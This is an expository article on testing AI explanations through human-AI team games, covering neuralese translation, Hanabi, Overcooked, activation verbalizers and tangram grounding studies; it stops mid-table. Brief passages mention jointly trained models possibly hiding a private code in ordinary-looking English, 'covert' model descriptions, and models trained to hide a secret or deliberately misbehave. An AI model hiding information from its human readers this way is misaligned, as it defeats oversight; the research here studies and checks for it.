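# Mixed human-AI team play as a test of whether an explanation is adequate

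## How team play can test an explanation

An explanation of an AI system is information for a person who works with it about how the system decides or what it intends. It can be a confidence score, a few highlighted words, a sentence about the system's next move, or a translation of its messages into English. A researcher can test an explanation by putting a person and the system on a team, giving the team a scored task, and checking whether it does better with the explanation than without it. A team with at least one human and at least one AI system sharing one score is called a mixed team.

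*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) provides a simple case. Two players look at the same two photographs of birds. One player is a trained agent, and only it knows which bird is the target. It sends a message of 64 numbers in a code it developed during training. A translator replaces the numbers with a short English phrase, perhaps about the bird's colour or size. The other player, a person, reads the phrase and picks a bird. If people pick the right bird more often with the translator than without it, that is evidence in the translator's favour.

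### The comparison

The quantity of interest is a difference between two averages:

E[score | explanation] − E[score | none]

Here E is the mean over many rounds and many people. Everything except the explanation must be the same in both conditions, including the agent, the task, the kind of person and the amount of practice. Researchers usually assign people to the two conditions at random, or have each person play under both in a random order. In the bird game, a person without the translator can only guess, and will be right half the time. If similar people are right eight times in ten with the translator, its value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

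The team that gets no explanation should still get the AI's recommendations, because an AI system often helps people before it explains anything. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each. People working alone answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those who also saw a simulated AI's recommendation got 68%, and those who saw the recommendation with an explanation got 74%. The explanation therefore added 6 percentage points. Comparing the last group with people working alone would give a difference of 28 points, most of which came from the recommendation. The simulated AI was right on about three plates in four, so a person who copied every recommendation would have done about as well as the people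 with explanations. A positive difference between the teams with and without explanations therefore shows that the explanation helped, but not that the team did better than the AI would have alone.

The same reasoning appears in research on robot teams. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed comparing two agents by picking a task and a competent team at random, removing one member, and having each agent take that member's place in turn. The teammates and task are the same for both agents, so any difference in average score comes from the newcomer. The with-and-without comparison is the same procedure with an explanation in the newcomer's place.

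The comparison can be misleading if the system itself changes. Some systems are explainable because their designers chose a simpler and perhaps weaker model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, therefore counts the AI's own capability as part of performance, along with how well the person and the system work together. Otherwise researchers could find that people work well with an explainable system and overlook that the ordinary version would have scored higher.

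### Two senses of "adequate"

The difference in team scores directly measures whether an explanation is good enough for a person to act on with this partner in this task. It doesn't reliably show whether the explanation gives the person true beliefs about how the system works. Somebody who understands a partner ought to play better with it, but Andreas and colleagues give a small example where better scores don't imply true beliefs.

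A hypothetical game has three shapes. One is large and has few sides, while the other two, a large hexagon and a small shape, have many. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only the words "few" and "many". The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. If the target is the hexagon, the accurate translation is "many", but the listener won't know which lever to pull, because one many-sided shape is large and the other is small. The word "few" is false, but it guarantees the right lever because the only shape with few sides is large. A translator tuned only for the score would choose "few", and the listener would win the round with a false belief about the shape.

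Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy for this reason. They wanted users to form true beliefs about a system's computations, and they evaluated belief and behaviour separately. The opposite failure is also possible, since a complete printout of the agent's internal parameters would be perfectly accurate but wouldn't help anyone pick a bird. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, similarly distinguish how useful an explanation is to people from how faithful it is to the model. They tested usefulness with trivia players and left faithfulness for later work.

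The two senses come apart in experiments as well as in invented languages, and the nutrition study contains an instance.

### Other ways to judge an explanation

The easiest alternative to team play is to ask people whether they are happy with the explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, but people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everybody saw the right answers during ten practice problems. A third of them also got an informative explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payment. Another third got an empty explanation that restated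 the answer, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation.

On ten further problems without help, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the group with no explanation by 2.87 and the empty group by 3.05. Yet the two groups with explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI that explained within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, which is convincing enough as a warning about satisfaction ratings. People took this test alone, so it measured what they had learned about pensions and not how they worked with a partner. The evidence that informative explanations helped is also stronger when they are compared with empty explanations than with none. The informative group earned significantly more bonus money than the group with no explanation, but its advantage in average error could have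 been due to chance.

A belief test is harder to pass. The researcher checks whether a person who has the explanation now holds true beliefs about the system or the input it received. The most common kind is the prediction test, in which the person predicts what the system will do next or on a new input. The right answer is whatever the system would output, even if that output is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues ran a prediction test and a decision task with nearly the same plates and explanations. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates that the AI already knew about, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. In the prediction test, 64% of predictions were correct with either kind. Overall performance in the decision task was also similar, but when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw the similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared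 with 48% for people who saw the ingredient list. Most participants said they trusted the ingredient list more. The researchers suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. The gap was measured with 65 people and only on the minority of plates where the AI erred, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

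How much a study can establish also depends on who takes part and how real the task is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels:

| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, often experts | The real task or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
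| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essentials | People predict a model's output from an explanation |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal stand-in for quality | A researcher counts how few features a model uses |

Studies become cheaper from the top of the table to the bottom, but their evidence becomes less direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the cheaper studies need support from the more expensive ones. For example, a count of features is weak evidence until someone has shown that using few features helps people. For the top level, they add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. An explanation may be better than none and still be much less helpful than one from a human colleague.

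Team play can fall at different levels, depending on the game. Feng and Boyd-Graber call their trivia study application-grounded, which is fair because thousands of students play that game for its own sake. A bird game with a human listener is closer to the middle row, because sorting pairs of birds is not a job people do.

### Three games

Much of the evidence comes from three games. In a reference game, one player describes a target and the other picks it out from several candidates. Both players see the candidates, but only the speaker knows the target. The team's score is the share of rounds in which the listener chooses correctly. Andreas and colleagues used pairs of colours and pairs of bird photographs, so guessing would score 50% on average. The listener's choice is also a guess about what the speaker saw, so a reference game is both a team task and a belief test. This is convenient,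 but it obscures the difference between the two.

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the score is the total after 400 timesteps. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The floor plans make this difficult. In one kitchen the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither can serve a soup alone, so one has to pass things to the other.

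Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everybody's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one number, and uses one of the team's 8 hint tokens. Discarding a card or finishing a stack restores a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its 3 lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, 25 at most, but a team that loses its third life gets 0. In much of the earlier research, such teams kept the points for cards they had already played, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The two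 scoring methods differ most for partners who misread each other, since they are the ones who run out of lives.

There are too few hints to identify every card, so good players rely on conventions, which are shared rules for reading an action or message as meaning more than it literally says. If a teammate tells a player only that one card is red, the player may conclude that the card is safe to play, because the teammate would otherwise have little reason to spend a token on the hint.

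### Partners who have never met

Conventions work only between players who share them. Suppose an agent learns a reference game in which it must identify a red or a blue square by sending only a 0 or a 1. It settles on 0 for red and 1 for blue, while a second agent, trained separately, settles on the reverse. Each agent scores 100% in self-play, where an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself. In cross-play, where the partners come from separate training, these two score 0%, which is worse than guessing. Across many independent training runs, about half of all pairs would happen to match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the same example on the road, where robots that learn in self-play to swerve left or right when they meet will crash half the time with robots from other runs.

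Something similar happens in full-sized games. Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents that scored 20 points or more with copies of themselves but close to zero with one another. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a code no human would guess.

A person can learn such a code from an explanation. Someone given the first agent's dictionary could play perfectly with that agent from the opening round, but would get every answer wrong by using it with the second agent. The team score therefore depends on both the explanation and the partner. An explanation helps most when a person first plays with an agent, because someone who plays long enough with feedback will work out the code unaided. The difference between the two averages will then shrink, even though the dictionary is as accurate as before.

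Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination. Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind the problem. The newcomer has had no chance to agree on a plan with its teammates, it can't reprogram them, and they all share a goal. The newcomer may still know something about its teammates, for instance from an expert who has dealt with them before. When the newcomer is a person, an explanation can provide this knowledge. The research has since spread to language models. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether agents built on them can work together in ordinary language with no agreed protocol.

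Zero-shot coordination is the narrower problem of cooperating at first meeting with a partner trained independently by the same method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score the full point with their own copies. But strangers have no shared reason to prefer any one of those nine, so if they choose among them at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. Only the tenth lever stands out, and a training method that leads every agent to it scores 0.9 at every first meeting.

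Success in zero-shot coordination doesn't guarantee success with people, because people aren't the product of a training method. Testing for success with people requires recruiting them, which is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a human proxy, a model fitted to human play that stands in for a human partner. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people per kitchen. They fitted the proxy to some of these games and used the rest to fit a separate model for training agents. They had to add a rule that made the proxy take a random action when it got stuck, for instance when it kept walking into its partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used far more data, over 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online site. They first trained a model to imitate those games, then improved it through self-play with a penalty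 for drifting from the human style.

A human proxy fitted to ordinary play cannot take in an explanation, so its score cannot show whether the explanation would have helped a person. Andreas and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building a model listener that reads English phrases and guesses what the speaker saw. Its guesses matched those of real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds.

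## Translating a learned message code for human partners

The bird game comes from an attempt to interpret messages that artificial agents send one another. By 2017 several research groups had trained teams of agents to coordinate by exchanging lists of numbers. The teams played well, but people could only guess at what the messages meant, usually by grouping the situations in which similar messages occurred and naming each group by hand. Andreas and colleagues called such a code "neuralese" and built a translator for it. They evaluated the translator with a belief test and, in one game, also by how well an agent and a human partner performed when they communicated through it.

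The idea of giving a person the receiving agent's job is slightly older. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) trained a sender both to play a reference game and to label images with their ordinary names, so that its symbols would move towards human usage. It then tested whether people could interpret the symbols, which amounted to replacing the receiving agent with a human. Andreas and colleagues trained their agents without anything to pull the messages towards English. They also worked out how a listener's beliefs relate to a team's score.

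### How the agents' code works

Each agent is a neural network. At every step, it takes in an observation, its partner's latest message and its own memory of earlier steps. It then produces an estimate of the value of each possible action, a new memory and its next message. The two agents share a reward, and training adjusts the messages along with everything else to increase that reward. This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any of the numbers in a message.

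A driving game shows why it is hard to guess what agents' messages mean. Two cars that can't see each other must each reach a goal without colliding. The agents driving them might report their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only announce when they enter and leave an intersection. Either strategy could work, so an observer who sees the cars arrive safely can't tell which one the agents use.

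Translation software usually learns from parallel text, meaning the same content in two languages. No parallel text exists for neuralese because nobody speaks it. Researchers can't easily create some by showing an agent and a person the same bird and pairing their messages, because the person might mention the colour of the wings while the agent signals the bird's size. Andreas and colleagues had only records of agents playing with agents, examples of human language about the same situations, and the situations themselves.

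### Meaning as belief

Their solution was to say that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about what the speaker saw. Let x_a be what the speaker sees, x_b what the listener sees, and z the message. The listener's belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x_a′) p(x_a′, x_b)

where the sum runs over every situation x_a′ that the speaker might have been in. This is Bayes' rule. A situation becomes more probable to the listener if speakers often send z in it.

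Suppose birds A and B are equally likely to be the target, and an agent sends a message nine times as often for A as for B. A listener who knows this will put a probability of 0.9 on A. Suppose also that people use the phrase "red head" four times as often for A as for B. A listener who hears the phrase will put a probability of 0.8 on A, which is close to the 0.9 that the agent's message should produce.

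The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how close two beliefs are:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) ln [β(x_a) / β′(x_a)]

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. For the agent's message and "red head", it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. A phrase that people apply equally to both birds would leave the listener with a belief of 0.5 for each bird and give a divergence of about 0.37, so "red head" is the better translation.

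Since a message can occur in many contexts, the translation score q is an average over them:

q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) | z, z′ ]

The average gives most weight to situations where speakers of both languages would be likely to use the two messages. The translator calculates q for each English phrase on a list and picks the phrase with the lowest q. It translates from English to neuralese in the same way.

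Nobody can compute q exactly for photographs, because the sums run over everything the two players might see. Andreas and colleagues therefore estimated it by sampling:

1. Draw a situation at random, consisting of what the speaker sees and what the listener sees.
2. Draw several distractors, which are other things the speaker might have seen given the listener's view.
3. Work out how likely each message is in the real situation and in each distractor, and turn these figures into the two beliefs.
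4. Calculate the KL divergence, weight it by how likely both messages are in the real situation, and average over many draws.

Step 3 requires an estimate of how often speakers send each message in each situation. For the agents, this comes from a small network trained to imitate their messages, and for people, from a similar network trained on examples of human language. The list of phrases is fixed in advance and contains single words for colours, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds, and every message that drivers sent more than three times. The translator therefore works like a dictionary and can't compose a new phrase to express something that people in the data never said.

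As a baseline, Andreas and colleagues used a more conventional translator, which they called "direct". It picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends its message. This method favors common phrases even when they carry little information. If people describe nearly every bird as small, "small" will be a likely translation of almost any message. A translator that uses the belief score can instead select a rare phrase if it matches the message well. For example, some drivers might give their position in absolute coordinates and others relative to a landmark. If the agent's messages match one group's phrases exactly and the groups share no phrases, the belief-based translator will use only that group's phrases, however few people belong to it.

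### The shapes game in numbers

The hypothetical game with three shapes shows the drawback of this choice. Suppose each shape is equally likely. The speaker's word "hexagon" gives the large hexagon probability 1. The listener's word "many" gives probability 1/2 to the hexagon and 1/2 to the small shape, so the divergence is 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The word "few" gives the hexagon probability 0, so the divergence is infinite.

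| Translation of "hexagon" | Listener's belief that it is the hexagon | KL divergence | Chance of pulling the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1/2 |
| "few" | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Averaged over all three shapes, a team with the accurate translator wins two rounds in three. If the translator renders "hexagon" as "few", the team wins five rounds in six. It then always wins when the target is one of the two large shapes, but when the target is the small one, the listener hears "many" and still has to guess.

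Andreas and colleagues accepted the lower score because true beliefs would also help people predict an agent's behaviour and diagnose its errors. The advantage of a true belief becomes clear if the levers are labelled "few sides" and "many sides" instead of "large" and "small". A listener who hears "many" for the hexagon will then always be right, and one who hears "few" will always be wrong. The false translation works only for the decision that its designer had in mind. It also misleads only a listener who takes the words literally. After enough rounds with feedback, a person might notice that this translator uses "few" for "large" and "many" for "small". That person would then hold true beliefs and win every round.

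### What accurate beliefs guarantee about the score

Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on how much a translator that ignores the listener's actions can hurt a team's performance. The proof covers a simplified game in which a speaker sends one message, a listener takes one action, and the reward r lies between 0 and 1. The listener is rational, meaning it picks the action with the highest expected reward under its belief.

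Let β be the belief that the original message z produces and β′ the belief that its translation z′ produces. Let U(z) and U(z′) be the best actions under β and β′, and suppose the average KL divergence between β and β′ is at most D.

The first step converts the divergence into total variation distance, δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two beliefs assign to the same event. KL ≥ 2δ² by Pinsker's inequality. The average of a square is at least the square of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average δ is at most √(D/2).

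The second step uses a property of δ. If two beliefs are δ apart, the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ when one belief replaces the other. The reward is such a quantity, so:

E_β[r(U(z))] ≤ E_β′[r(U(z))] + δ

E_β′[r(U(z))] + δ ≤ E_β′[r(U(z′))] + δ

E_β′[r(U(z′))] + δ ≤ E_β[r(U(z′))] + 2δ

The first and third lines apply the property of δ. The middle line holds because U(z′) is by definition the best action under β′. Together, the lines show that the reward of a listener who knows the speaker's language exceeds the true reward of one who hears the translation by at most 2δ, which on average is no more than 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

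This is a weak guarantee unless the translation is very good. To be sure of losing less than 0.1, a team needs a D below 0.005. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is at least 1 and no longer informative, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no team could lose more than 1. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a D of 0.69 and a bound of 1.18, although the actual loss is 0.5. The bound is loose for good translations too. In the example with two birds, it allows a loss of 0.27 for "red head", but the team loses nothing because the listener picks bird A either way.

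The proof also assumes that the listener knows exactly how speakers use each phrase and updates by Bayes' rule. Because D is an average over contexts in which both messages are likely, a phrase with a low D could still mislead somebody in a context where people wouldn't normally use it. Andreas and colleagues offered the result as intuition about idealized games, and it seems right to treat it that way.

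Although accurate beliefs limit the loss of reward, a high reward is possible even when the beliefs are arbitrarily inaccurate. For example, when the target is the hexagon, "few" earns the full reward even though the divergence is infinite.

### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the translator on reference games with colours and birds and on the driving game. In the belief test for driving, the listener reads a translated message and guesses which of two situations the speaker was in. In the reference games, the belief test score is also the team score. A translator that picked messages at random provided a second baseline.

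The table gives the share of correct guesses. The last column shows how the same listener did with a speaker of its own language.

| Game and direction | Random | Direct | Belief | No translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to model of a human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to model of a human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
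| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to model of a human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching came first in every row. Its lead over the direct method was small when agents listened to human descriptions of colours and birds, and much larger when the translator turned the agents' messages into English. For colours, the model of a human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with human descriptions. Andreas and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and that translation preserved it. The translator may also have favoured phrases that the listener model interpreted especially well, because both learned from the same kind of human data.

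The driving game is the only one with a separate team score, and that score did not show which translation method informed the agent better. When a human speaker's messages went to an agent, the agent identified the speaker's situation 61% of the time with belief matching and 45% with direct translation, which was worse than the 50% it managed with random messages. Yet the teams completed the task in 67% of games with either translation method, and in 64% with random messages.

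A team score can rank translations only to the extent that success depends on the messages, and here the completion rate left little room for a difference. Two agents that shared a code completed only 71% of games, so perfect messages might have added about seven percentage points to what random ones achieved. The test set was also small, so a completion rate near 67% has a standard error of almost five points if each of the 100 held-out games counts once. The average reward was more sensitive, at 1.54 for belief matching, 1.49 for direct translation and 1.35 for random messages, compared with 1.93 for two agents. Even so, belief matching's advantage over direct translation was only 0.05.

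### Who the humans were

None of these scores came from a live person playing with an agent. For colours and birds, existing colour names and descriptions of bird photographs stood in for the human player. The bird "speaker's" message was a frequent two-word phrase from the descriptions of a photograph. Nobody had chosen the phrase to distinguish that bird from another, which may be one reason it helped agents so little.

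Andreas and colleagues collected the driving data by having pairs of people play the game. They recruited the players on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them they were driving in thick fog with another car on the road. Each player had to send at least one message, and messages could be one to three words long. The pairs played 382 games, and the researchers set aside 100 for testing.

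To measure the team score, the researchers replayed one person's recorded moves and messages alongside an agent. The recording couldn't react to the agent's messages, so a better translation of them into English couldn't have raised the score. The experiment tested whether an agent could accommodate a person whose words had passed through the translator. The driving score doesn't measure whether a person can work better with an agent after reading its messages, which is the more relevant question for explanations.

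The model listener stood in for the human on the receiving side, scoring how well a set of words fitted a situation regardless of their order. Its reported match with real people was 77% on driving and birds and 83% on colours. The results give the same figures for the model's accuracy with human speakers. This suggests, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly, that "matching" meant identifying what a human speaker had described rather than agreeing with human listeners' guesses. If so, the figures show that the model understood human descriptions fairly well, but they are weaker evidence of how people would have understood the translations.

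### Live people and learned codes

Later experiments had people act as listeners, though mostly without a translator. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) trained agents to refer to ten classes of image with messages that were points on a plane. Participants saw eight of the points with English labels. They then saw an unlabelled ninth point and two images, one from each of the remaining classes, and chose the image the point most likely referred to. They were right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Since the ninth point was new to them, they must have learned something about the code as a whole from the labelled points. However, the reported accuracy covers pairs of an animal and a vehicle, so participants needed only a rough sense of which part of the plane held animals and which held vehicles. Participants did nearly as well, at 66%, with a map derived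 from an ordinary language model's representations of the labels, and the difference could have been due to chance.

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), people played a search game with agents in real time. A parent searches a grid for a lost child, and the child can help by sending a token that stands for a region of the grid. Each participant played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. Nobody told the participants what the tokens meant, so they had to learn the meanings from the results.

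The researchers compared two codes. In the structured code, tokens with similar internal representations referred to nearby places, and the screen arranged the tokens accordingly. In the other, all tokens were equally different from one another, and the screen used the same layout but placed the tokens in it at random. Of the 106 people recruited, 76 completed the session and passed the attention check. Teams with the structured code needed 12.74 steps per round, compared with 13.64 for the others, a small but statistically significant advantage.

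That advantage came from the rounds in which the person was the child and sent the tokens (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, the codes didn't differ significantly. An orderly display therefore helped people send tokens, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them interpret the agents' tokens. The display also wasn't the only difference between the two groups, because their agents used different kinds of code.

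In a second game, Karten and colleagues did provide a translation. Each participant steered one car through a junction full of agents' cars that the participant couldn't see, and software turned the agents' messages into warning triangles that showed how likely each square was to contain a car. This is close to drawing the belief β on the screen. The researchers varied how often the agents sent messages, and teams did better, with less mental work for people, when the agents communicated at a suitable rate. Because all participants had the triangles, the experiment couldn't show what the translation itself contributed.

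Newer agents often communicate in English from the start, but they can still drift away from it. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people tried to pick the right image out of ten using a model's descriptions. They succeeded 85% of the time with its ordinary descriptions and 31% of the time with its covert ones.

### Words for a language model's internal state

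The recent methods most similar to the neuralese translator work on a single language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model has read so far. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model at Anthropic, an AI company, to put activations into words. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close.

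This resembles a reference game in which the speaker must convey its whole internal state. A score of 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The pairs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle hide a private code in normal-looking English, much as agents in self-play settle on arbitrary signals. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

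The explanations still contain many false statements. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective doesn't require explanations to be readable or accurate. It rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, just as a translator tuned for the score in the shapes game would choose "few".

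Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They gave an explanation to a language model that couldn't see the original text and asked it questions about the text and what came next. A second judge compared each claim in the explanation with the text. With Anthropic's four released verbalizers, the first model answered between 79% and 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. Yet more than three quarters of the checked claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. When Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalizers, usefulness and unsupported claims rose together.

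One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text gives a performer's stage name and his real name. The explanation conveys that the passage is about somebody's real name, but it invents several names for him. A reader could answer a question about the topic correctly and still misidentify the person. The judge checked claims only against the text, so some unsupported details may reflect associations that were present in the activation. This can't justify the invented names, because they contradict one another.

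Lek and colleagues also compared how well the reader answered two-choice questions with the right explanation, with no explanation, and with the explanation of a similar text for which the other answer was correct. Late in training, the right explanation improved the reader's predictions by 0.31 to 0.49 nats over having none, while the wrong explanation made them worse by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and a coin-flip guess falls 0.69 nats short of a perfect prediction.) Comparing only right and wrong explanations would therefore show a large difference, mostly because the wrong one misleads readers. The benefit a user would receive is the improvement over no explanation.

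Two sets of explanations can be equally useful to a reader but differ considerably in how many of their claims are true. Lek and colleagues tried a reward that gives credit for narrowing down the possible activations, even when this doesn't improve the single best guess. On one model, the share of unsupported claims fell from 78% to 61%, while accuracy on the classification questions stayed at 84%.

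A right answer may also come from the translator's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. A model given only the input text matched or beat the better of two verbalization methods. The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people, and verbalizers reading its activations got none of those facts right. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the verbalizer, it reported many of them. A person with such a translator might make better decisions while learning nothing about the system. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison in which the translator has no access to the system's internals, or questions it can't answer from other sources. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes the second approach,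 with tests such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and asked them to judge whether the edit would change another model's behaviour. In one case, a model described the range of a programming function incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Some predictors saw only the conversation and the edit, which set a demanding baseline. Others could also consult a verbalizer or one of two other tools that read activations.

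None of the tools helped the predictors tell effective edits from ineffective ones. On 1,294 proposed edits, the predictors' scores changed by −0.012 to −0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and all of these changes were compatible with zero. The predictors used the tools, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out. The verbalizer's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never stated that one caused the other, which the predictor needed to know.

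Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had got a better result with a different task. They asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with a verbalizer succeeded more often than those without. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to detect because it shows up in the activations as a topic that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the conversation already, where the predictor can read it without help.

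## Describing objects to a human or an AI partner

The translator that Andreas and colleagues built could only choose phrases from a fixed list, whereas people who work together make up names for things as they go and keep the ones that work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied this in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams, odd-looking figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to reproduce that order by talking with the director. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

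At first, pairs could need several sentences to identify a figure. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director who first says that the figure resembles someone trying to climb stairs and then explains where the feet are. Over the six trials, pairs came to use short names and needed fewer turns to agree on a figure.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained this as a process of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks about it or suggests a better one. Both are responsible for making sure the matcher has understood before they move on, and they try to keep their joint effort low. Psychologists call this process grounding, and they call the shared knowledge it builds common ground. The matcher can accept a description just by saying "okay" or letting the director go on to the next figure. This signals that she believes she has understood,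 but she may be wrong, and the director will then carry on with a false belief about what she has done.

Researchers judge whether understanding has built up by how often the matcher is right, how many words the pair uses and how much of its earlier wording it reuses. None of these measures is convincing alone. Accuracy can rise because the director describes everything at greater length. The word count can fall because the players have given up, and a director who keeps repeating a bad description will score well on reuse.

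Human pairs usually improve on all three. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) reports on a collection of 83 tangram games between people. In the first round, matchers who could not reply were right 77% of the time and those who could were right 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Over six rounds, accuracy rose from 78% to 96%. Most of the improvement therefore came with repetition, since the chance to ask questions made little difference at the start.

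### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the task with people and an AI model in every combination of roles. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.) The director described 12 baskets without obvious names, one at a time, in a chat window. The matcher picked them out of a slightly larger set and could ask as many questions as necessary. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order, and both players saw their score after each round.

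The AI player was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zeng and colleagues set its reasoning to "none" so that it would reply at conversational speed, but their prompt made it list likely confusions before each message. People knew that their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was. Eighty-nine pairs completed the four rounds.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round (points) | Change in words per round |
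|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 | −75 |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | +11 (not significant) |
| AI | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | −25 (not significant) |
| Human | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |

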